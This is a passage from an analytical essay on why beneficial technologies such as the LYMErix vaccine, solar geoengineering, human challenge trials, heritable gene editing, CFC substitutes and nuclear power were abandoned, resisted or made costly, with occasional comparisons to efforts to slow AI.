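The Lyme disease vaccine LYMErix does not fit well into any one of these categories. Ticks spread Lyme disease, which can harm the joints, heart and nervous system if untreated. The FDA approved LYMErix in 1998 after it prevented about three-quarters of cases in a trial.

The vaccine was hard to sell. It required three doses over a year and gave incomplete protection, so people still had to watch for ticks. The manufacturer had tested it only on people aged 15 to 70, so children could not have it. The committee that advises the American government on vaccines gave it a lukewarm recommendation. Paul Offit, who was a member, says in a CNN story republished by the Cary Institute that the committee "really killed that product".

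Some recipients of LYMErix then reported arthritis, and one hypothesis blamed a component of the vaccine. An FDA panel examined the reports and found no association with the vaccine, and later research never confirmed one. These findings cannot rule out a very rare side effect, but they do not support the fears that spread at the time. Sales collapsed anyway, and the manufacturer, now called GSK, withdrew the vaccine in 2002, citing poor demand. It also settled a lawsuit over the alleged side effects.

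CIDRAP's *Lyme disease vaccine shows over 70% efficacy in phase 3 trial* attributes the fall in sales to safety fears, while Offit blames the committee. Both could be right, since a patient who has heard an alarming story is easier to put off if the official advice is half-hearted. This case differs from antibiotics because Lyme disease does not pass from person to person, so the vaccine protects only the people who take it, and they could in principle pay for that protection. GSK's problem was that too few people wanted it. Because people act on what they believe about a product, a false rumour of harm can reduce demand as much as a true one, and the lawsuits that follow add to L, the builder's expected loss.

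Pfizer and the French company Valneva have developed a successor to LYMErix. Like LYMErix, it makes the body produce antibodies that enter the tick as it feeds and keep the bacteria from leaving the tick. The new vaccine covers six variants of the bacterium found in North America and Europe and leaves out the component that people had blamed for arthritis. The companies tested it on 9,437 people aged five and over.

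Pfizer and Valneva (2026) announced in March that the vaccine had reduced confirmed cases of Lyme disease by 73.2 per cent, counting from 28 days after the fourth dose. But fewer people than expected had caught the disease during the trial, so the estimate was very uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 15.8 to 93.5 per cent, and the trial missed its main statistical goal because the lower bound was below the minimum the companies had set in advance. A second analysis, which counted cases from one day after the fourth dose, did meet that minimum, with an estimate of 74.8 per cent and an interval of 21.7 to 93.9. The vaccine very probably works, but it is still quite unclear how well. The companies reported no safety concerns.

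In August, Pfizer and Valneva announced in *Pfizer et Valneva annoncent l'acceptation pour revue par l'Agence européenne des médicaments* (2026) that the European Medicines Agency had agreed to assess the vaccine. BioPharm International explains that this means the application is complete, not that the regulator has accepted the evidence. In late November, ABC Bourse's *Valneva confirme ses prévisions 2026 malgré un chiffre d'affaires inférieur aux attentes* (2026) reported that Valneva expects the main regulatory decisions in 2027.

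Dogs have had a Lyme disease vaccine for years, but even if one is approved for humans, people may not take it. The need is considerable, since about 476,000 Americans are treated for the disease each year. Scientific American's *Lyme disease is spreading* quotes Ondrej Hajdusek, a parasite biologist, who says that people will probably need a booster before each tick season and that public acceptance may be the main practical question. The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has promoted scepticism about vaccines, and officials could again recommend a Lyme vaccine only weakly.

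### What lower costs can change

Video calls needed lower costs and a shared platform, and smartphones provided both. A price cut alone would have helped the Picturephone less, because its first customers would still have had few people to call. Most AI products don't have this problem, because people can use them alone, on devices they already own.

Lower costs would raise demand less for LYMErix's successor. A free vaccine might attract people who would otherwise hesitate over the price, but not those who think it will hurt them. People with that fear would need better evidence that the vaccine is safe, or advice from somebody they trust.

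Even if plazomicin had cost nothing to make, its $800,000 in sales could not have paid for the sales staff and safety monitoring that an approved drug requires. A lower price would not have persuaded doctors to use it more freely, and freer use would have been bad for public health. Most people who benefit from an antibiotic in reserve will never take it, so a health service or government has to pay on their behalf.

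## When do side effects and moral objections stop a technology?

LYMErix failed because too few patients wanted it. Other technologies would have helped many people, but opponents who thought the technologies were dangerous or wrong stopped them. These cases matter for AI because many people who want to slow it down worry about harm to the public, and would still worry if every AI company made a profit.

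AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studies cases in which concern about harm to others outweighed a large gain. The decision-maker need not share that concern, so the project includes companies that give in to campaigners as well as companies that hold back out of conscience, though only the latter are exercising restraint.

The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading. They choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it, including how much value people gave up and what made them resist. This method can establish that such cases exist but not how common they are, because nobody has counted the temptations that people gave in to.

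Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the project. AI Impacts gives a tenfold range for the value forgone in each case.

| Technology | Who held back | Value forgone | Earliest date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet | Global organisations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 |
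| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during covid | 1974 |

Most of these gains would have gone to the world, and whoever went ahead might have captured very little of them. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. In the builder's rule, B would be enormous and s tiny, as with an antibiotic held in reserve. A technology with a tiny s can go unbuilt even if nobody objects to it.

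### Reflecting sunlight

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo threw sulphur high into the atmosphere, where it formed fine particles that reflected sunlight and briefly cooled the Earth. Stratospheric aerosol injection would copy this effect by releasing particles from aircraft or balloons. The particles gradually fall out of the air, so the releases would have to continue for as long as people wanted the cooling.

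AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of solar geoengineering at $1–10 billion a year. Side effects, such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer crops, might cost another $100 billion or less. Avoiding most of the damage from climate change would be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

Heninger estimates that geoengineering might leave a large country acting alone better off by around $10 billion a year, which is between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the world's benefit. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies earn $10–25 billion a year and might like to protect their market, but their net gain would be marginal and they could lose customers in the backlash. So only large countries had much incentive to act, and even theirs was modest given that acting could start a serious quarrel with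 other governments. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a similar finding, that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

The benefit is also far less certain than the estimates suggest. Heninger judges the risks to be much smaller than those of letting warming continue, but GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) calls the effects highly uncertain and lists possible damage to the ozone layer and changes in rainfall. Tang and Kemp's *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2024) asks whether large-scale use could be worse than climate change itself. One danger is that a war or a financial crisis could interrupt the particle releases after decades of greenhouse gas buildup, and the postponed warming would then arrive very quickly. GAO also considers the equipment for large-scale use immature, so it is debatable whether the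 technology is feasible yet.

### The balloon that never flew

Opponents have mostly stopped geoengineering long before large-scale use. Until 2006 scientists published only one or two papers a year on it, which Heninger attributes to a taboo. Then Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel prize for work on the ozone layer, called for research, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Nearly all of this work used computer models.

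In 2014, Harvard researchers proposed an outdoor solar geoengineering experiment called SCoPEx. It would have released a few kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon and measured what happened to the particles and the surrounding air. An ordinary plane flight releases more material, Talati (2025) notes in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*. SCoPEx would have been the world's first outdoor experiment of its kind, according to Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* Harvard set up an independent advisory committee in 2019, with Talati as a member.

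The team first planned a flight to test its balloon platform. It was to launch in June 2021 from Kiruna, in the Swedish Arctic, and would carry no particles and no equipment for releasing them. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind the project, pointed out that there had been more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights in 2019 alone.

The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups demanded that the flight be cancelled. The council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society. Harvard's committee recommended public engagement in Sweden before any research there. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, saying that scientists were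 divided about geoengineering (*Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled*, 2021).

Some scientists replied that not doing the research could be even riskier. Global Resilience Institute's *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* quotes the climate scientist Ken Caldeira, who thought the world might one day need solar geoengineering urgently. But the team suspended work in August 2023, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, and gave up in March 2024. Frank Keutsch, who led the project, said it was time to focus on other research, while Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the shutdown to years of setbacks and local opposition.

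Asking for permission earlier might have helped, but a project that didn't ask was also stopped. In 2024 a team led by the University of Washington sprayed sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to test equipment for brightening clouds. The team had checked that the experiment was legal but had not properly told local officials or residents. The city council stopped the experiment, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

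Governments won't use the technology without evidence that it is safe, but getting that evidence requires outdoor experiments, which opponents block partly because nobody has shown that the technology is safe. GAO wrote in 2026 that field tests were still needed to learn how the particles change over time and interact with clouds. Gruener (2026) complains in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could ever use the technology responsibly, and proposes 45 research activities to find out.

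But more tests would only partly break the loop. Releasing a few kilograms of chalk can teach researchers something about the chemistry of a plume, but not about how the monsoon would be affected. And no measurement would have resolved the Saami Council's complaint that outsiders had made the decision without them.

### Startups and bans

Private companies are now developing ways to reflect sunlight. Stardust Solutions, founded in 2023 by three Israeli physicists, has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particle and ways to disperse and monitor it (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It intends to patent the particle and sell to governments, and it has hired lobbyists in Washington. This is an attempt to increase s, because nobody can charge each person on Earth for cooler weather, but a company that owns the particle can charge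 a government that wants to use it.

Talati criticised Stardust for working without outside oversight or peer-reviewed results. A critic quoted by the German broadcaster DW was sceptical about private money "where the whole issue is trust". *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reported that Stardust published its own safety guidelines in April 2026. The company says it is doing research, not deployment.

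A much smaller American company, Make Sunsets, has deployed the technology, though on a scale too small to affect the climate. Since 2022 it has sent up balloons of sulphur dioxide and sold "Cooling Credits" to pay for them. Mexico responded to its first launches by announcing a ban. By December 2026 the company had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

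Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have also banned geoengineering. Legislators in 29 American states introduced 70 more such bills in the latest session, and one passed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. The article attributes the bills to misinformation, above all the false belief that aircraft trails are chemicals sprayed to control the weather. These laws are weak evidence of restraint, because a state gives up very little by banning something nobody is doing there. They also can do little to prevent deployment, because particles released elsewhere would spread around the globe.

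Scientists' opposition to geoengineering seems to be weakening. Hundreds of researchers had signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of the field, but in October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Britain's research agency ARIA is spending £56.8 million on a programme that includes five small outdoor experiments.

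Talati worries that protest most affects the researchers who are most open about their work. Harvard published its plans and its experiment was cancelled after protests, while Stardust attracted little attention until it had raised tens of millions of dollars. Some scientists now wonder whether they should be less transparent. If they are, opposition meant to keep the technology under public control could instead put it under private control.

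### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give some people the vaccine and others a placebo, then wait for enough of them to catch the disease, which can take tens of thousands of participants and many months. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect a much smaller number of volunteers and get an answer within weeks. The volunteers have agreed to the risk, unlike city residents exposed to aircraft noise.

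Human challenge trials have a good safety record. A review cited by the American think tank IFP found no deaths and 24 serious adverse events among more than 15,000 participants between 1980 and 2023. Covid was more worrying because it was new and could cause lasting illness. But by the time British researchers submitted plans for a covid study, the estimated risk of death for a young, healthy volunteer was 1 in 250,000 (Rosenheck, 2022, *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*). Volunteers were plentiful. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports that 38,659 people from 166 countries had signed up with one campaign group.

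Research on people in America needs approval from an ethics board. These boards owe much of their authority to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors in Alabama followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for forty years without treating them or telling them the truth. Newspapers exposed the study in 1972, and Congress passed the law behind today's boards in 1974.

Korzekwa argues that regulators, including these boards, face lopsided incentives. If they approve something that goes wrong, people blame them. If it goes well they get little credit, and if they refuse something that would have saved lives, hardly anybody finds out. Such a board approves a trial only if

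c × G > b × H

where G is the expected benefit to the public, H is the expected harm to volunteers, c is how much credit the board gets for each unit of benefit, and b is how much blame it gets for each unit of harm. Suppose a trial infects 100 people at a risk of 1 in 250,000 each, so H is 0.0004 deaths. Suppose also, with invented figures, that it has a 1 per cent chance of bringing a vaccine forward by enough to save 10,000 lives, so G is 100 lives. A board that weighed all lives equally would approve at once, and so would one that blamed itself a thousand times more for a volunteer's death. But if c is zero, the board refuses however large G is.

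Real boards cannot be that extreme, since they approved the trials behind the 15,000 participants. They were probably not the main obstacle during covid either. Researchers first proposed covid challenge trials in March 2020, but they would have needed to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus, find facilities and work out a safe dose. Estimates of how long this would take ranged from a few months to more than a year. Meanwhile, the American government spent over $18 billion on developing and making several vaccines at once, and Pfizer and Moderna began enrolling people in large ordinary trials on 27 July. The virus was spreading so fast that these trials did not have to wait long for infections.

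Johnson & Johnson and America's National Institutes of Health prepared for challenge studies but never infected anyone. Only Britain went ahead, in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. An essay in Cato Unbound (2021) urged other countries to follow. Rosenheck says that a volunteer's death might have damaged public trust in vaccines, a risk that is very hard to measure and may have mattered more than the danger to the volunteers.

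AI Impacts' estimate that refusing challenge trials led to 100,000 to a million deaths looks high. Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science*, which favours such trials, cites an estimate that vaccines prevented 235,000 American deaths in their first ten months, or about 23,500 a month. Korzekwa suggests that challenge trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. Having vaccines a month earlier could well have saved tens of thousands of lives worldwide, but only if factories had also been able to deliver the doses sooner. Saving a million lives would have required a much longer head start, so a challenge model would have had to be ready within weeks of the first proposals.

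Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling their vaccines two months earlier. A company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers might not have survived the scandal. For these companies, s was small and L was huge, so self-interest is enough to explain their caution.

### Cloned and gene-edited children

AI Impacts also lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case but has not investigated it. Cloning is the older of the two main techniques. To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell and implant the resulting embryo. Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned this way, two live births from 79 embryos implanted in 21 mothers. So human cloning is probably feasible, but only with a terrible number of failed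 pregnancies, and no birth of a human clone has ever been verified.

Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and many other countries have similar laws. The United States has no federal ban, but some states have their own. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005, with 34 countries voting against it. Such patchy laws would not stop a determined billionaire. Lack of interest probably explains the absence of human cloning as much as the law does, because infertile couples can use IVF or a donor and very few people want a genetic copy of themselves. A few decades may also be too short to call this a lasting refusal.

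Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit, has more potential customers but is also more widely illegal. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. None expressly permitted it. Since 2015, Congress has forbidden the FDA to consider applications for trials.

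In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable CCR5, a gene HIV uses to enter cells. Other scientists were appalled. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and nobody knew what else they might do. The children didn't need the edits either, because clinics could already wash the sperm of a father with HIV to keep him from passing on the virus. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime.

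One scientist with a small team broke the norm against heritable human genome editing, which nearly the whole field supported. But nobody is known to have followed him, and the scandal strengthened the norm. Eighteen prominent scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium in 2019, and in May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year ban.

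Investors are nevertheless interested again. In 2025 an American startup called Preventive announced about $30 million for research on heritable editing, and another, Manhattan Genomics, set out to correct inherited diseases in embryos. Preventive says it will not go further unless it can show that the technique is safe. The startups' main commercial problem may be that couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually test several embryos and implant a healthy one, so editing adds little unless all their embryos carry the disease. The market for enhancements such as greater intelligence would be much bigger, but thousands of genes affect intelligence, each very slightly, and nobody knows how to change enough of them safely.

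### Replacing CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were already in refrigerators, spray cans and foam all over the world by 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so this was a global externality.

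CFCs were phased out of spray cans first, because other propellants were cheap and pumps or roll-on sticks could replace many of the cans. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Replacing them in refrigeration was harder. DuPont, the biggest producer, had looked for alternatives but cut back the work because none could compete with CFCs on price. In 1986 it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market for them was large enough.

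Governments created a market for CFC substitutes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out and provided money to help poorer countries comply. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Once the law had removed the cheaper competitor, DuPont could hope to earn more from new, patented chemicals than from CFCs, which anybody could make. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its sales. The company announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

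Every country has now ratified the Montreal Protocol, and production of ozone-destroying substances has fallen by about 99 per cent. But some people cheated, and emissions of one CFC began to rise around 2013. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air, and emissions fell again after the discovery became public.

Governments delayed the ban on CFCs for uses that had no good substitute. Asthma inhalers kept using them for years under special exemptions, until companies had developed and tested new propellants. The same treaty, science and diplomats applied to inhalers and spray cans, so the difference in timing is good evidence that substitutes mattered. Many of the replacements for CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well.

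### Why some objections succeed

Five things helped opponents in these cases, though none of them worked everywhere.

| What helped | Clearest cases | Where it was weak or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' norms | Sunlight reflection before 2006, gene editing | He Jiankui ignored them |
| Regulators blamed for harm but not for delay | Challenge trials | Britain approved a covid study |
| Warning shots | Tuskegee, the gene-edited twins | Sunlight reflection had no disaster |
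| Early timing | Sunlight reflection, cloning, gene editing | CFCs were already in mass use |
| Available substitutes | CFCs, gene editing, covid trials | Asthma inhalers |

Norms among scientists are powerful because fields are small and their members depend on each other for grants, jobs and publication. But in a small field, one respected person can also end a norm, as a chemist did with the taboo on discussing sunlight reflection. Norms last longer when the law backs them. For example, a scientist who edits an embryo today risks prison as well as the contempt of colleagues.

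The effect of a warning shot is harder to judge. Opponents of challenge trials still cite Tuskegee, but Korzekwa points out that people who already dislike a technology will naturally cite the most memorable example. The 1974 law followed so soon after Tuskegee was exposed that the scandal very probably caused it. The evidence is less clear for the ozone treaty. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, which alarmed the public, but nobody had proved that CFCs were responsible when governments signed the treaty two years later.

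People give up less by refusing a technology when there is a substitute. Embryo testing is one for most families with a genetic disease, and fast ordinary trials served as one in developing covid vaccines. For sunlight reflection, the obvious substitute is cutting emissions, which costs far more. If warming gets much worse, governments will give up more each year by refusing to reflect sunlight, and opponents will find it harder to hold them back.

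A technology is easier to stop before it has an industry with factories, customers and workers to defend. A letter, a cautious committee and a worried space agency were enough to stop SCoPEx. CFCs already had such an industry, and removing them took a treaty, a fund and years of chemical research. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo among researchers could hold back AI as it did geoengineering, because AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built their careers on it.

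## Was nuclear power held back by cost or by public fear?

Nuclear power had many defenders by 1970, including manufacturers, electricity companies and governments, but within a decade Americans had almost stopped ordering reactors. Since 1978, American companies have started and finished building only two, units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

AI Impacts concludes from cases like nuclear power that technological development is not inevitable. On this view, regulators responding to public fear made reactors too expensive to build, and something similar could happen to AI. But if reactors would have become too expensive anyway, nuclear power, like Concorde, is poor evidence that people can turn down a profitable technology.

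A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine. The fuel is cheap, but construction accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the cost of the electricity, according to the Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Part of that money goes on safety, because the fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material, so the cooling has to work even in a badly damaged plant.

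### How costs fell and then rose

Jessica Lovering and colleagues collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all power reactors ever built. They used overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in one night. American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Those begun ten years later cost nine times as much.

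Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, used the same data to estimate learning curves. He fitted the equation

c = a × xᵇ

where c is the cost per kilowatt, x is all the nuclear capacity the world has started building so far, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. The learning rate, 1 − 2ᵇ, is the fraction by which cost falls each time x doubles. Lang fitted separate curves before and after the point where each country's costs turned upwards.

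| Country | Learning rate before the reversal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% |
| France | 34% | −28% |
| West Germany | 28% | −82% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% |
| India | 7% | −54% |
| South Korea | No reactors yet | 33% |

A learning rate of −94 per cent means costs nearly doubled with each doubling of capacity. Costs stopped falling and began to rise in the United States in the late 1960s, and elsewhere a few years later. Lang thinks American troubles may have spread to other countries.

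The early falls in reactor costs are less impressive than they look. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, point out that the first American reactors were small demonstration plants, very different from later ones. The next group, ordered from 1964 to 1967, was sold under turnkey contracts, in which the manufacturer promises a finished plant at a fixed price. Manufacturers were trying to win customers and lost a lot of money on these contracts, so the prices understated what the plants cost to build.

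Lang's results also depend on counting the whole world's capacity. South Korea began building when other countries already had many reactors, so world capacity doubled only a few times while Korean costs were falling. Korea's learning rate drops from 33 per cent to 12 per cent when measured against its own capacity.

### What a halt does to the learning curve

Lang's early learning rate for all the countries combined was 24 per cent. Suppose reactors really do get cheaper at that rate, and a rival kind of power station costs $1,000 per kilowatt and is otherwise as good. In the table, which uses invented costs, new safety rules raise the cost of a reactor by half once a country has built 20 gigawatts (GW), or about 20 large reactors.

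| Capacity built so far | Cost per kilowatt, no new rules | Cost per kilowatt, new rules at 20 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 20 GW | $1,520 | $2,280 |
| 40 GW | $1,155 | $1,733 |
| 80 GW | $878 | $1,317 |
| 160 GW | $667 | $1,001 |

Without the rules, reactors become as cheap as the rival once about 58 GW has been built. Getting there from 20 GW costs about $7 billion more than building the rival instead, which a government might well pay. With the rules, reactors don't become as cheap as the rival until 160 GW, and the extra cost is about $50 billion. If that deters everyone, building stops at 20 GW and the cost stays at $2,280. Reactors would then look like an expensive technology that nobody wants, even though further building could have made them cheap.

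Korzekwa makes this argument in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, adding that opposition prevented small experiments with new designs. (It is less clear that AI depends on use in this way.) A long halt can even raise costs, because experienced workers retire and suppliers leave the business. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020), recent Western projects have helped rebuild those supply chains.

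The argument fails if reactors do not get cheaper with practice. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and, separately, the four most-built standard designs. Costs rose within each of the four designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. But the rules were changing while companies built these plants, so the data cannot show whether practice would have lowered costs under stable rules.

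### Did regulation raise American costs tenfold?

Korzekwa writes that safety oversight increased the cost of building American plants tenfold. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, also report a roughly tenfold increase between the 1960s and the 2000s, but they attribute it to labour and material costs and a lack of standard designs as well as stricter rules.

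A 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress estimated that regulation had multiplied costs by 2.76 between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. If total costs rose ninefold by the late 1970s, later rules and everything else multiplied them by about another 3.3. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to more rules, which added an estimated 10 per cent to a new plant's labour costs and 15 per cent to its material costs.

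Much of the damage came from the timing of the rules. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and changes often applied to plants already half built. An engineer who knows in advance that a pipe must pass through a beam can design a hole for it. If the beam is already in place, workers may have to cut it, strengthen it or reroute the pipe while others wait. A survey of workers at nuclear sites found that each lost about 11 hours a week waiting for tools and materials, 8 hours to overcrowding and poor coordination between crews, and nearly 6 hours redoing work. Regulators probably caused much of the redone work, but a shortage of tools was more likely the managers' fault.

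Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one common type of nuclear plant into 61 parts. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Meanwhile, the steel and concrete that workers installed per hour fell by 40 to 50 per cent. Productivity fell in American construction generally, but five to six times faster in nuclear projects. At two recent projects, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

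The researchers also studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30 per cent of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and checks interfering with work on site. The Institute for Progress describes this figure as the minimum share of the rise in whole-plant costs between 1976 and 1988 that was due to regulation, but it covers only the direct cost of the containment building, which was 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant. The figure also excludes some effects of safety concerns, such as the much thicker steel shell that was the biggest single cause of the later increase. That shell was part of a new design meant to cool the reactor in an emergency without operators.

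Delay also adds interest, which overnight cost figures leave out. Suppose a company spends $5 billion at an even pace and pays 8 per cent interest. If construction takes five years, interest adds about $1.1 billion. If it takes twelve years, interest adds about $3.2 billion, even if the workers and materials cost no more.

Slower growth in demand also held nuclear power back. American electricity use grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so companies no longer needed all the power stations they had ordered. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot have caused the decline by itself.

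Regulation was probably the largest single cause of the American cost increase in the 1970s, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the entire tenfold rise. Regulation is also different from public fear. Designers had not considered earthquakes at all until a plant was proposed near the San Andreas fault, and rules that correct such a mistake are part of what a safe reactor costs. Fear had a clearer effect later, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, tried to exempt materials with very low radioactivity from its controls. Protesters demanded that the commissioners resign, five states banned the waste from their landfills, and the NRC abandoned the exemption.

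### Where opponents had little influence

France built 58 reactors with very little public interference. The government announced its main programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a parliamentary debate, one state company ordered the reactors in large batches, and protests in the mid-1970s changed almost nothing. If public fear alone drove up costs, French costs should have stayed low.

In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, Grubler (2009) estimates that the cost per kilowatt of building French reactors rose by a factor of about 3.5 between the first and the last. He had no cost figures for individual reactors, so he inferred them from yearly spending and construction dates. Different assumptions gave factors between 3 and 4.2. The first reactors took a little over five years to build, and the last four took more than ten years.

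Grubler mainly blames design changes for the extra cost of French reactors. France began with a proven American design, moved to bigger reactors hoping to save money, replaced American parts with French ones, and ended with an entirely new French model. The changes made the reactors safer, but he doubts that safety explains much of the extra cost. Planners had also overestimated demand, expecting France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, when it used 430. To keep skilled workers employed, the industry stretched out construction, which raised costs further.

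*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) used figures that the French national auditor published in 2012. It found a smaller increase in costs, and that costs fell when France repeated the same type and size of reactor. Koomey and colleagues object that the auditor left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs and reported reactors in pairs, which hides differences within each pair. Both studies still found that the larger reactors cost more.

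South Korea is the best evidence that costs can fall. A single company designs, builds and runs its reactors, and it started by importing large foreign ones instead of developing its own. The Breakthrough Institute, the think tank behind Lovering's study, concludes in its summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, that the variety of national records shows nuclear power does not inherently get more expensive. Koomey and colleagues reply that costs rose in nearly every country from the 1970s onwards, and that the Korean figures come from the company itself, with no independent audit. The United Arab Emirates, where a Korean company built four reactors, provides some evidence that costs can fall. The project went 25 per cent over budget, but the fourth unit cost half as much as the first.

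Liu and colleagues found that China's nuclear construction costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed about level since. China builds most of its reactors in five to six years. Its factories make some components for half the price of imports, and its state-owned companies can borrow cheaply and count on stable rules. Other countries could copy some of this, but an American company would struggle to borrow as cheaply.

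The US Navy is another test case, because protesters and local governments have little say over its reactors. It has built more than 500 reactor cores, reusing one design in 98 submarines, and has often kept costs under control. A nuclear ship still costs more than a conventional one, about 1.5 times as much according to a 1961 naval study. Experience building reactors and stable designs would therefore have made American nuclear power stations cheaper, but perhaps not cheaper than coal or gas.

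### Italy, Germany and France

Italy had four nuclear plants when a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in 1986. In a referendum the next year, Italians voted against nuclear power by large majorities, and the country had closed all its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 wanted to build new ones. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and that June 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected the plan.

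Germany did not start building any new nuclear plants after 1982, when rising costs and local opposition made them unattractive. In 2010 the existing reactors still produced about a fifth of the country's electricity. Angela Merkel's government extended their lives that year, but after the Fukushima accident it decided to close them all. The last ones shut in April 2023.

The German government closed reactors that their owners would have continued to run. Cost cannot explain these closures, because the owners had already paid to build the reactors and could run them cheaply. Some American reactors also closed early, but Merrifield (2020) told Congress that cheap natural gas and subsidised renewable energy were mostly to blame.

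France has the same neighbours, saw the same accidents and still gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. It also exports electricity to Italy, so Italian homes partly run on the technology that Italian voters rejected. Those exports made the ban easier to live with. Austria has banned nuclear power stations too, but such decisions have never added up to a worldwide ban. (Nuclear weapons, which are subject to treaties, are a different matter.)

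### Lives and money forgone

According to figures AI Impacts cites, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, gas about 3, and nuclear power 0.03. The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Most of the Fukushima deaths counted came from the evacuation, and the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation.

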